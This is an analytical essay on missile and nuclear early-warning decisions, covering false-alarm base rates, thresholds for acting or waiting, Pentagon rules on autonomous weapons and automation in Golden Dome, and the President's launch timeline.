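Secrecy also distorts the record, though it is hard to say in which direction. Governments hide embarrassing failures, which makes warning systems look safer than they are. But hundreds of dull alarms that crews correctly dismissed also go unreported, while the frightening ones become books and films, which has the opposite effect. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known. That is hard to check, since the public learned of the 1983 alarm only about ten years later. Other nuclear states, such as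 China and Pakistan, have disclosed far less.

The record also contains no real nuclear attack, so it cannot show how often the same people would have dismissed one. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, which would have led him to dismiss a small attack or an accidental launch too. The missile officers who ignored a mistaken order might also have hesitated over a genuine one. Petrov later put the odds that the 1983 alarm was real at 50/50. The Soviet Union could tolerate a mistake by him mainly because it did not plan to fire until warheads had landed.

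## How likely must an attack be before acting beats waiting?

Petrov's 50/50 odds would easily justify firing an interceptor, but would come nowhere near justifying firing a nuclear missile. Both conclusions follow from a short calculation that combines an estimate of how likely the attack is with a comparison between the harm of acting on a false alarm and the benefit of acting on a real attack.

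### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a real missile attack comes once every 1,000 years, and a false alarm that convinces the operators comes once every 10 years. Over 1,000 years, the operators will see 101 convincing alarms, 100 of them false. The chance that a convincing alarm is real is therefore 1 in 101, or about 1%.

The sensor in this example never misses an attack and gives a serious false alarm only once a decade. Nearly all its alarms are still false, because real attacks are even rarer. Statisticians call the underlying frequency of an event its base rate. People who forget the base rate can easily conclude that an alarm is probably right because the sensor is rarely wrong.

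If we add a radar that detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, then over the same 1,000 years it will confirm, on average, 1 of the 100 false alarms and 0.95 real attacks out of 1. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If the radar detects nothing, the chance that the alarm is real drops to about 0.05%.

Multiplying odds is a quick way to account for more sensors. The radar is 95 times as likely to report an attack when there is one as when there isn't, so its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, from 1:100 to 95:100. Confirmation from another equally good sensor would raise them to about 90:1, a probability of 98.9%. This works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently.

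*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear systems, describes the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses in early warning. If AI cut the radar's wrong confirmations from 1% to 0.1%, a confirmed alarm would be real about 90% of the time.

### Where the threshold lies

Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *B* the gain from acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

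*p > C / (B + C)*

If *C* is the $70 million price of an interceptor fired at an apparent ICBM, and *B* is 1,000 times that, or $70 billion, the threshold is about 0.1%. A single unconfirmed alarm with a 1% chance of being a real attack is ten times over that threshold. Firing at every such alarm would waste one interceptor a decade.

That value of *B* is low for a shot that might save a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. But *C* can be much more than the interceptor's price if another country might mistake the shot for an attack or the object might be an airliner. If a battery's target is either a missile that would kill 150 people or an aircraft carrying 150, the threshold is 50%.

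For nuclear retaliation, *B* is only the benefit of launching now rather than after the warheads land, not the whole value of being able to retaliate. This benefit may be small, because both the United States and Russia have enough well-hidden weapons to retaliate after a first strike, as Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* explains. If launching early would save 100,000 lives by destroying weapons the enemy had held back, and a mistaken launch would start a war that kills 100 million people, the threshold is 99.9%.

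The threshold is lower if an early launch is expected to save more lives. If it saved 10 million, the threshold would be 91%. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), rapid launch has no appreciable security benefit. That would make *B* zero and the threshold 100%, so no warning could justify an early launch.

Warnings have the lowest threshold because issuing one usually does little harm. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the choice facing a US Navy analyst in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. They assumed that an alert would be one hundred-thousandth as bad as a successful surprise attack on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where the fleet was based. If the only options are to alert the fleet or do nothing, the analyst should alert it when the chance of an attack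 is above 0.001%.

The table applies these thresholds to the alarm in the example.

| Act | Cost if wrong | Gain if right | Threshold | One alarm (1%) | Confirmed alarm (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a fleet | 1 unit | About 100,000 units | 0.001% | Act | Act |
| Fire at an apparent ICBM | $70 million | $70 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Fire at a possible airliner | 150 lives | 150 lives | 50% | Hold | Hold, narrowly |
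| Launch nuclear missiles before impact | 100 million lives | 100,000 lives | 99.9% | Hold | Hold |

### When the next report is worth the wait

The threshold rule treats the choice as now or never, but often another report is on its way. Waiting for it helps if the alarm is false and the report exposes it. If the attack is real, waiting can only do harm. It is therefore better to wait as long as:

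*(1 − p) × share of false alarms the report exposes × C > p × loss from waiting in a real attack*

In the interceptor example, suppose one alarm puts the chance of a real attack at 1% and a radar is about to report. The radar identifies 99% of false alarms, so waiting for it saves about $69 million on average. If the wait fits within the slack, the only loss in a real attack comes from the 5% chance that the radar misses it and the crew holds fire. That loss averages $35 million, which is less than the saving, so the crew should wait.

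If waiting would use up the time for a second shot, however, the crew should fire at once. In the earlier example, the chance of stopping the warhead was 80% with two shots and 55% with one. When the radar's misses are included, waiting gives up about 35% of the gain in a real attack, an average loss of about $240 million.

Waiting for a report is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If saving the city were worth $700 billion, firing would be justified above a 0.01% chance of attack. The chance would still be 0.05% if the radar detected nothing, so the crew would have no reason to wait for the radar report.

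With nuclear retaliation, waiting can save far more lives than it loses. Suppose both sensors have reported an attack, and leaders could wait until the predicted time of impact, when they would learn for certain whether the alarm was real. On average, waiting would save 51 million lives by preventing a mistaken launch and lose about 49,000 by delaying a justified one. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the American warning system, notes that an alarm is probably false once the predicted time of impact has passed, as in October 1979.

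Blum and Paté-Cornell's analyst also gains from waiting. The Japanese carriers needed at least four and a half days to reach striking range of Oahu, and the American fleet needed two days' notice, so an alert on the first day would have disrupted training with no benefit. The model recommends waiting until 2 December, five days before the attack, and then alerting Oahu, although its estimates made Manila Bay a much more likely destination for the carriers. Even on 6 December, its estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%.

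This result depends on estimates of loss that are based only on what the paper calls "the authors' sense of history". The model also assumes that war is coming sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption would be badly wrong for nuclear warning, where every alarm so far has been false.

### How wrong the numbers can be

Nobody knows how often to expect a nuclear attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that forecasters lack the usual data for calibrating their estimates, since nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* advises analysts not to give numbers at all. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in 100.

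That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but the decision may not depend on it. If the costs and sensors stay the same and only the frequency of real attacks changes, firing an interceptor at a confirmed alarm is worthwhile even if real attacks come only once in 900,000 years. Launching nuclear missiles on the same alarm is worthwhile only if they come more than once a year. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates could differ by a factor of 50 and the two men could still agree on both decisions.

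The estimates of harm are also guesses, and a leader who valued an early launch a thousand times more highly would reach a different answer. But that leader would at least have to state that value to do the calculation.

### Sensors that fail together

The 49% figure holds only if whatever causes a false satellite report has no effect on the radar. According to notes on his work by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Defense Secretary, thought it very unlikely that separate sensors would give false reports on the same day. But he also warned that the system might defeat itself if the sensors could fail in the same way.

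Marsh's thesis estimates how much longer it would take for an accidental war to occur under dual phenomenology, which requires two types of sensor to detect an attack before the President launches. She treated the six threat assessment conferences that NORAD recorded between 1977 and 1983 as roughly one serious false alarm a year. If the President launched on a warning from one type of sensor, an accidental war could come after as little as a year. Under dual phenomenology, two false alarms would have to overlap long enough for someone to carry out a launch, which she took to mean starting within 27 minutes of each other. The expected wait then rises to 19,467 years.

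She considered this estimate cautious because it counts two faults in the same type of sensor as a double alarm. But it isn't cautious about shared causes, such as the faults in NORAD's own equipment that caused most of the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Even if her figure is right, a double alarm isn't reliable enough for retaliation. If real attacks came once in 1,000 years and double false alarms once in 19,467 years, a double alarm would be real 95% of the time, which is below the 99.9% needed.

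Suppose instead that one convincing false alarm in 100 has a cause that fools every sensor. In the original example, a confirmed alarm would then be real only 32% of the time instead of 49%. Adding sensors could not raise the probability that an alarm was real above 50%, because there would be one false alarm of this kind and one real attack every 1,000 years. For that probability to reach 99.9%, failures that fool every sensor would have to be rarer than once in about a million years, and no one can establish that from a few decades of experience.

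Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with the problem by treating dependent sources as one. The rule is sensible for a warning officer too, but the officer would need to know which sources share a weakness.

### Crises and enemies

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm should then count for more. If real attacks came at a rate of one every 10 years during the crisis, a single alarm would be real half the time and a confirmed alarm 99% of the time.

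Warning rules can easily exaggerate this effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Any two could justify high confidence, so in a crisis, when strategic intelligence already counted as one, a single sensor was enough. That makes sense only if the crisis makes an attack about 95 times more likely, as a second sensor's agreement would in this example. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it, even though equipment can also break down by chance during a crisis.

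The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a sequence in which one side raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm, the other side notices and responds, and the response looks like evidence that the alarm was real. That response isn't independent of the alarm, so it should add almost nothing to the estimated odds of an attack.

An enemy can also manipulate the base rate, and no fixed threshold solves this because the enemy can learn the threshold. If an enemy could stage 10 convincing false alarms a year, a single alarm would be real only 0.01% of the time, which is below the interceptor's threshold. A crew that followed the rule would then wait for the radar, giving the enemy that much more time in a real attack. A crew that fired at every alarm would use up the stock of 44 interceptors in less than five years.

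The policy itself may affect how often attacks come. The Hudson Institute says that reducing the risk of deliberate nuclear use may increase the risk of accidents, and vice versa. In the example, a country that launched on every confirmed alarm would start about one war by mistake and suffer one real attack every 1,000 years. Promising to wait would prevent the mistaken war, but if the promise more than doubled the rate of real attacks, there would be more wars overall. With Marsh's much rarer double alarms, a 5% rise in real attacks would cancel the benefit. So the more people trust the sensors, the more reason they have to worry about deterrence and the less reason they have to wait.

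### Published estimates of accidental war

Engineers estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by breaking them into steps and estimating the chance of each. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this method is established in nuclear power and spaceflight but is hard to apply to nuclear deterrence. Several groups have tried it on false alarms.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies, from launching on warning to launching only after impact. Their inputs were the reliability of the sensors, communications and launch controls, and what they called a very crude analysis of how many weapons would survive an attack. For each policy they calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond. Both errors also matter in judging a human reviewer. Choosing a policy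 still requires a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other, which *B* and *C* express.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. The danger in their model comes from alarms that officers can't resolve in time.

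A rough calculation shows how such a result can arise. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats, a rate of about 21 per 30-day crisis. Suppose officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve each one, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. If leaders have 12 minutes to decide, there is a 49% chance that at least one alarm will still be unresolved when their time runs out. If they have 20 minutes, the chance is only 7%. The drop is this large only because of the assumed distribution, and Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has checked it against much data.

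Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although many of these conferences concerned real Soviet test launches. Marsh also objected to the model's assumption that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Both objections are fair, and the second matters more. An unresolved alarm puts a leader under pressure, but the leader can still refuse to launch.

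Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that the US or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They assumed that a crisis between the two countries begins in about 2% of years, with a range from 0 to 6%, and lasts 13 to 30 days. They took the false alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 and ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations of inputs. The average result was a 2% chance of a launch per year, and the median was 0.9%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

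These results depend heavily on how likely a leader would be to launch after a false alarm had reached the highest level. For calm times, the team found only one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and nobody launched. They started by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusted for that case, which gave an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average there stayed at one in two.

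Both figures seem much too high for a decision to start a nuclear war. Oddly, the method can also give a higher estimate of the risk when the historical record is less alarming. Podvig now doubts that Yeltsin faced any such decision during the 1995 alarm, but removing that alarm from the data would raise the estimated chance of a launch in calm times from one in three to one in two. The paper acknowledges a similar effect, in which fewer past false alarms raise the model's estimate of how far each new one will go.

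The team also thinks it probably overestimated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, but left out many other ways a war could start. It assumed terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, and says this may be wrong. NORAD has not published its false alarm figures since the mid-1980s, so the available data are old. The team's check against history was also weak, because 37 years without such a war rule out only an annual risk above about 8%.

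*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later working paper (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), includes false alarms among 14 routes to nuclear war. This avoids treating accidents as the whole risk, but each extra route adds more probabilities that no one can measure.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch for systems that use AI. No current model is precise enough to show whether a country had met such a limit. Barrett and colleagues' 90% range, for example, runs from 0.02% to 7% a year, a factor of 350.

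The model's comparisons between policies are more useful than its totals, because many of the same doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison. In the main version of the model, leaders have almost no time to decide when the apparent attack comes from a nearby submarine. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be confident that the other had done so, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. In the version where only crises are dangerous, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. There would be just as many false alarms, but officers would have time to resolve more of them.

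## How do military planners trade speed against false alarms?

US Strategic Command applied two standards to missile warning in its instruction SI 534-16. Warnings of missiles heading for North America had to be unambiguous, while warnings of shorter-range missiles, sent to forces and allies in a region, had to be fast, and the command accepted more false reports in exchange.

The instruction dates from September 2011. Strategic Command released a redacted copy in 2018, after a freedom of information request from the Nautilus Institute, the research group that Hayes directs. Hayes notes that a newer version may have replaced it, so crews may now work differently, though he thinks the main design still applies.

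### Two standards of warning

Strategic warning goes to leaders who may have to decide about nuclear weapons, and Strategic Command wrote that "there is little room for error" in such warning. The designers of the Soviet Oko satellites similarly accepted later warning in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Theatre warnings are mostly meant to get people to take cover. Because the missiles arrive so soon, regional commanders adopted "assured" warning, to use the instruction's term. The name is a little misleading because it means a warning will arrive in time, though it may still be false.

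A rough example shows why it can make sense to accept false alarms in exchange for faster warnings. Suppose a base has 1,000 soldiers who need up to 60 seconds to reach a bunker, with their times spread evenly, and an immediate warning gives them exactly 60. A 10-second check would leave about 167 of them outside when a missile lands. If being outside raises a soldier's chance of dying by one percentage point, the check would cause about 1.7 more deaths in each real attack. A false alarm that stops work for 20 minutes wastes 333 working hours across the base. Even if nine warnings in ten were false, the check would save only 3,000 working hours for every 1.7 deaths it caused.

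But people who hear too many false alarms stop running for shelter. If more than a sixth of the soldiers began to ignore the siren, more soldiers would be outside than if the crew had spent the 10 seconds checking. Fast warning therefore needs some limit on false reports. Strategic Command scores theatre warnings on ten measures, but it redacted them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set such a limit.

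### Sending first and checking afterwards

Theatre crews check their reports, but much of the checking happens after they send them. A unit that detects a launch opens a conference call and names the launching country and, if the regional command wants them, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center hears this at the same time as the forces in the region. Its staff then work out whether the launch was real, say which information they know to be false, and describe the worst case.

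This order suits warnings because a crew can cancel one that turns out to be false. But the cancellation may not reach everyone. Strategic Command told crews to expect no reply from some users during a real attack, because those users would have more urgent things to do. If a fault keeps producing false reports, a unit may stop transmitting until the fault is fixed, but then it can't send real warnings either.

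In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice. Strategic Command calls this safeguard two-action release. One person takes both actions, so nobody else checks the decision. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action.

Relaxing the rule that requires a second press to confirm a report probably saves a second or two per report and loses little protection. A second press guards against a slipped finger but not a mistaken belief, which is why a confirmation prompt did not stop Hawaii's false alert in 2018. Still, a slip does more harm in a crisis, when the people who receive the report are more likely to believe it. After the false alarms of June 1980, the Joint Chiefs instead required more checking.

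### What the word "unambiguous" can hide

Strategic Command repeatedly called for unambiguous information but accepted in the same document that mistaken reports are unavoidable. Hayes thinks it misleading, "if not delusional", to design a system that assumes leaders will get unambiguous information. One way to reconcile the command's two statements is to read "unambiguous" as a standard for what crews are allowed to report, not a description of what their sensors show.

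A crew with unclear data must either hold its report back and risk missing an attack, or send it with more confidence than it has, as NORAD did in October 1979. If an officer could instead report a probability, such as a 30% chance of attack, leaders could better decide whether to wait.

Hayes also worries about errors spreading from a region to the national system. During the Cold War, experts took some comfort in the loose connections between regional commands, because a mistake in one might not spread. Today the same satellites and the same control station in Colorado supply both theatre and strategic warning. The two kinds of report travel over separate networks, but crews have to categorise each launch correctly. Strategic Command calls a mistake here "mistyping" and warns that the category prompts commanders to take particular actions.

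### Automatic warnings between Iran's two attacks

In April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and a number of attack drones at Israel. The US Space Force helped provide warning through its Joint Tactical Ground Stations (JTAGS), which receive satellite data directly and pass warnings to forces in their region. In 2011, the stations were in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan.

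Lt. Gen. Douglas Schiess, a Space Force commander, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* that planners had designed the warning system to handle "tens" of missiles at a time. He said it gave the necessary warnings in April, but some warnings came late and crews misidentified the types of some missiles.

If an operator took 10 seconds to classify and confirm each missile, 120 missiles launched together would take 20 minutes, longer than a theatre missile usually flies. Four operators sharing the work would need five minutes, but even that would use up much of the time people have to shelter from the missiles confirmed last.

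Operators normally tracked each missile, determined its type and sent the report after confirming it. Schiess described them as "on the loop", but in the terms used here they were in the loop, because a person had to confirm each report before it went out. Between Iran's April attack and its next one in October, the Space Force worked out how to let JTAGS release some reports without that confirmation.

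It limited this to what Schiess called "a specific situation". Commanders wanted to avoid a case in which "we might mistype that there's an attack against North America". Schiess didn't describe the conditions. One plausible rule would allow automatic release only for missiles launched from Iran on short paths, since Iran had no known missile that could reach the United States. An officer would have to confirm anything that looked like a longer flight. This would confine most mistakes to the region, where the standard already allows them.

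Schiess said that "we were much faster" by October, but automation may explain only part of the improvement. Crews had trained against a repeat of the April attack, and commanders had learned to bring in extra staff when intelligence suggested another attack. The Missile Defense Agency had also cut the time for a software update to less than a week. Schiess did not say how many seconds automatic release saved or how many false reports it sent, if any, so the October attack is weak evidence of how well automatic release works.

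### What the Pentagon requires of automatic weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to an automatic warning, because a warning is not a weapon. The directive first came out in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

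The directive does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A commander who sets the conditions for automatic fire may therefore be exercising enough judgement, even if nobody approves each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

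An autonomous weapon, in the directive's definition, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before troops receive them. Three kinds of weapon that could kill people can skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.
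- Operator-supervised weapons may defend a base or vehicle with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- Operator-supervised weapons may defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.

The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles covers most automatic missile defence. Those weapons must still undergo testing and legal review and follow the general rule about human judgement. The exemption applies only when the target is equipment, not people. The Department of Defense's 2012 version was narrower, covering only fixed defence of crewed installations and defences aboard the vehicle itself. The 2023 text added networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base it protects. This suits missile defence, because a distant battery or radar may have the better view, but it makes the limits of "local defense" less clear.

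The directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation", but both could be defined by the slack for each attack. The slow sea-skimming missile in the earlier example leaves a ship 71 seconds for human review, so one such missile would not be time-critical, while the fast missile, which leaves 10 seconds, would be. An attack would count as saturation once the queue for review used up the slack, which happened at the thirteenth slow missile. Definitions like these would stop a commander from using automatic fire only because it was convenient.

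The table applies the directive to some of the systems discussed so far. The classifications are an interpretation, not official rulings.

| System | Likely category | Senior review before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot or Aegis firing automatically to protect a base or ship | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No |
| Ground-based interceptors defending the American homeland | Semi-autonomous, if people choose the incoming group and the kill vehicle only homes in on it | No |
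| Space-based interceptors firing automatically | Autonomous, and operator-supervised only if someone can stop them in time | Probably |
| Software that assigns Golden Dome's targets | Disputed | Unclear |
| Automatic release of missile warnings | Not a weapon | No |

The space-based interceptor probably needs review because defending a whole country is hard to describe as local defence of an installation. An operator must also be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does "unacceptable levels of damage". Without an override link to the interceptor, the operator could not stop it after launch. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

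The directive addresses the trade-off most directly in its definition of "failure". The Pentagon wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but says this does not mean "never engaging targets". That is sensible, because a defence should not be judged only by its wrongful shots. But the directive gives no number for "acceptable", so the officials who approve a weapon still have to decide how many airliners or friendly jets it may put at risk for each missile it stops.

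Some of the more practical rules address mistakes crews have already made. Displays must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the machine does, a distinction the officer in the 2003 Hornet shooting misunderstood. Crews must also receive clear information about the state of their equipment, which might have helped the Gettysburg's crew. Issuing a rule does not by itself fix either problem, since the Gettysburg shooting happened almost two years after the Pentagon issued this one.

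### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

Much of the argument concerns what should count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the definition include software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that hits the target. In missile defence, Golden Dome's command software could choose both the target and the interceptor, so officials who reviewed only the interceptor could miss the part of the system that decides when to fire. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions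 Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried more about haste. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing matters particularly for weapons that fire in seconds, because testing is one of the few chances to find a mistake while there is still time to think about it.

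Congress may put some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The military would also have to record how each system selected its targets. An interceptor in orbit might need an override link to meet the requirement for a way to intervene.

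The bill would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the bill's most useful provision for missile defence. If the database also recorded the shots that crews rightly refused, it would help planners estimate whether human review was worth the delay.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the draft does not explain what human judgement would look like. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It is firmer on nuclear weapons, and would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one.

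### Who changes Golden Dome's setting

In September 2026, Gen. Michael Guetlein said that Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. He told Defense Daily that the system needs AI to combine sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat and assess the damage afterwards.

Turning on automatic fire only in a crisis makes sense because nearly every apparent attack in peacetime is false. Suppose there are 300 space launches a year and an automatic system has a 1% chance of wrongly firing at each. If the system ran all year, the chance of at least one wrongful shot would be about 95%. If commanders turned it on only during a 30-day crisis, with about 25 launches, the chance would fall to about 22%. That is still alarmingly high, and a mistake during a crisis could do more harm,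 but keeping automatic fire off in peacetime avoids much of the risk.

Peacetime mode leaves a country vulnerable to a surprise attack, because human approval for a boost-phase shot would often come too late. Switching to automatic fire after a launch would not help, since discussing the switch would take up the same seconds. Someone would have to change the setting beforehand, based on intelligence about an enemy's intentions. They would be judging the political situation instead of the object on the screen, with more time but possibly worse evidence.

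Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then handle alone, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes the system change modes. An enemy planning a surprise attack could keep its forces quiet so that the system stays in peacetime mode. An enemy that wanted to provoke a wrongful shot could raise tension until the Americans turned on automatic fire, then launch a harmless rocket.

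Unclear authority can also leave a defence unable to act. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe drones that flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. More automation would not have solved that problem, because nobody had decided what an automated system should be allowed to do.

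Military planners try to manage this trade-off by writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. A usable rule would name who can change the setting, what evidence they need, which launch areas it covers and when it expires. It needs an expiry time because tension can last for months, and a commander who has turned on automatic fire may not want to be responsible for turning it off. The two-action rule for warnings is a small version of this. It lets the site commander relax the safeguard, but describes the trigger only as a crisis or war.

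The rule must also specify which human tasks the machine takes over. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US Army planned to begin by defining what people do at each operator's terminal in its air defences. That is a good place to start, because "more automation" could mean that software sorts tracks faster or that it fires without approval, and only the second removes the human decision to shoot.

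Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that Golden Dome's public contracts cover interceptors and satellites but no rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon, and no model for rehearsing such a rule. They work in the industry and want the government to pay contractors for this work, so they have an interest in the complaint. The programme has at least begun to test the connections. Its vice director told DefenseScoop that the early trials stressed the system over the largest ranges yet, and that planners wanted "to learn where failure is".

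### What Israel's sirens can teach

Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's public warnings as a model. The Home Front Command, the part of the Israeli military that protects civilians, can warn people within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement. It wrote the rules beforehand and has practised them against thousands of real launches.

This may not describe every Israeli warning. The Israeli officer quoted earlier described soldiers who learned of a rocket five seconds after launch, and spoke of deciding how much of the country to alert. The two accounts could refer to different periods or different kinds of attack. Either way, people made the important choice before the launch, when they set how large an area should hear a siren and how strong the radar evidence had to be.

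The comparison supports automatic warning much more strongly than automatic fire, because the authorities can cancel a false siren a minute later but cannot undo a hit on a satellite launcher. A rule that is good enough for sounding a siren could therefore be far too loose for firing a weapon.

Israel also has much more evidence that its rules work. If an automatic rule has handled 3,000 launches without a mistake, and future launches are similar, its operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. After only 10 successful tests, they could rule out only error rates above 26% with the same confidence. Operators of space-based interceptors will have no data from real attacks before the first one, and their tests will be few and expensive.

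Golden Dome's operators could still collect better evidence on wrongful shots by running the automatic firing rule with the interceptors locked and recording what it would have attacked. At 300 space launches a year, one year without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1% per launch. Ten years without one would lower that limit to 0.1%. The record would be less useful if an enemy disguised a rocket as a missile, and it would provide almost no evidence of how often the system would miss a real attack.

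## Does a nuclear retaliation have to be ordered before the missiles land?

No, the United States could wait for the warheads to explode and still devastate the country that sent them, because its missile submarines at sea would almost certainly survive. But it keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing before the warheads land. The pressure on the President to decide quickly comes mostly from that option.

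### The President's minutes

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the steps that must fit into the 30-minute flight of an ICBM or the 15-minute flight of a missile from a nearby submarine. Warning crews have three minutes after the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. Officials then set up a conference call, and the head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the options, in as little as 30 seconds if the threat is urgent. After the President decides, the Pentagon's command centre checks an identity code and sends the order. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the decision.

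Ground radars should detect an ICBM about 10 minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). For an ICBM attack, the table assumes that the President waits for this detection and then has a two-minute briefing. For a submarine attack, it assumes that radar confirms the missiles during the first assessment, because they are launched from much closer.

| Step | ICBM attack | Submarine attack |
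|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min |
| First assessment | 3 min | 3 min |
| Further wait for radar, while advisers join the call | 6 min | None |
| Briefing | 2 min | 30 s |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 min | 5 min |
| Left for the decision | 13 min | 5 min 30 s |

The submarine figure is close to Blair's estimate of six minutes or less. The ICBM figure is probably too high, since the usual estimate is under 10 minutes. Someone has to find the President, who may be asleep or on the move, and aides may be hurrying him to a bunker or an aircraft during the call. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often didn't join the call in time, and sometimes none of them did.

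A President who didn't wait for radar confirmation of an ICBM attack would have six more minutes to think, but the warning would have come from only one kind of sensor. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

Nobody further down the chain of command is likely to catch a mistake. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and any two crews can launch all 50, even if the other three refuse. The crews sit in underground bunkers and, as Knight-Boyle points out, would know almost nothing about why the order was given.

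### What waiting would lose

The main loss would be the silo missiles. The United States has about 400 of them, at fixed locations that an enemy knows. Each carries one warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least as many warheads as it destroyed.

Launch on warning does little to protect the bombers. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and Blair says that loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. A surprise attack would catch them on the ground whether or not the President launched the missiles in the silos. In a crisis, crews could load the bombers beforehand and take off on warning, and commanders could call them back if the alarm was false. A directive that Reagan signed in 1981 told the military to be ready to launch recallable bombers on warning, but not to rely on launching anything irrevocably.

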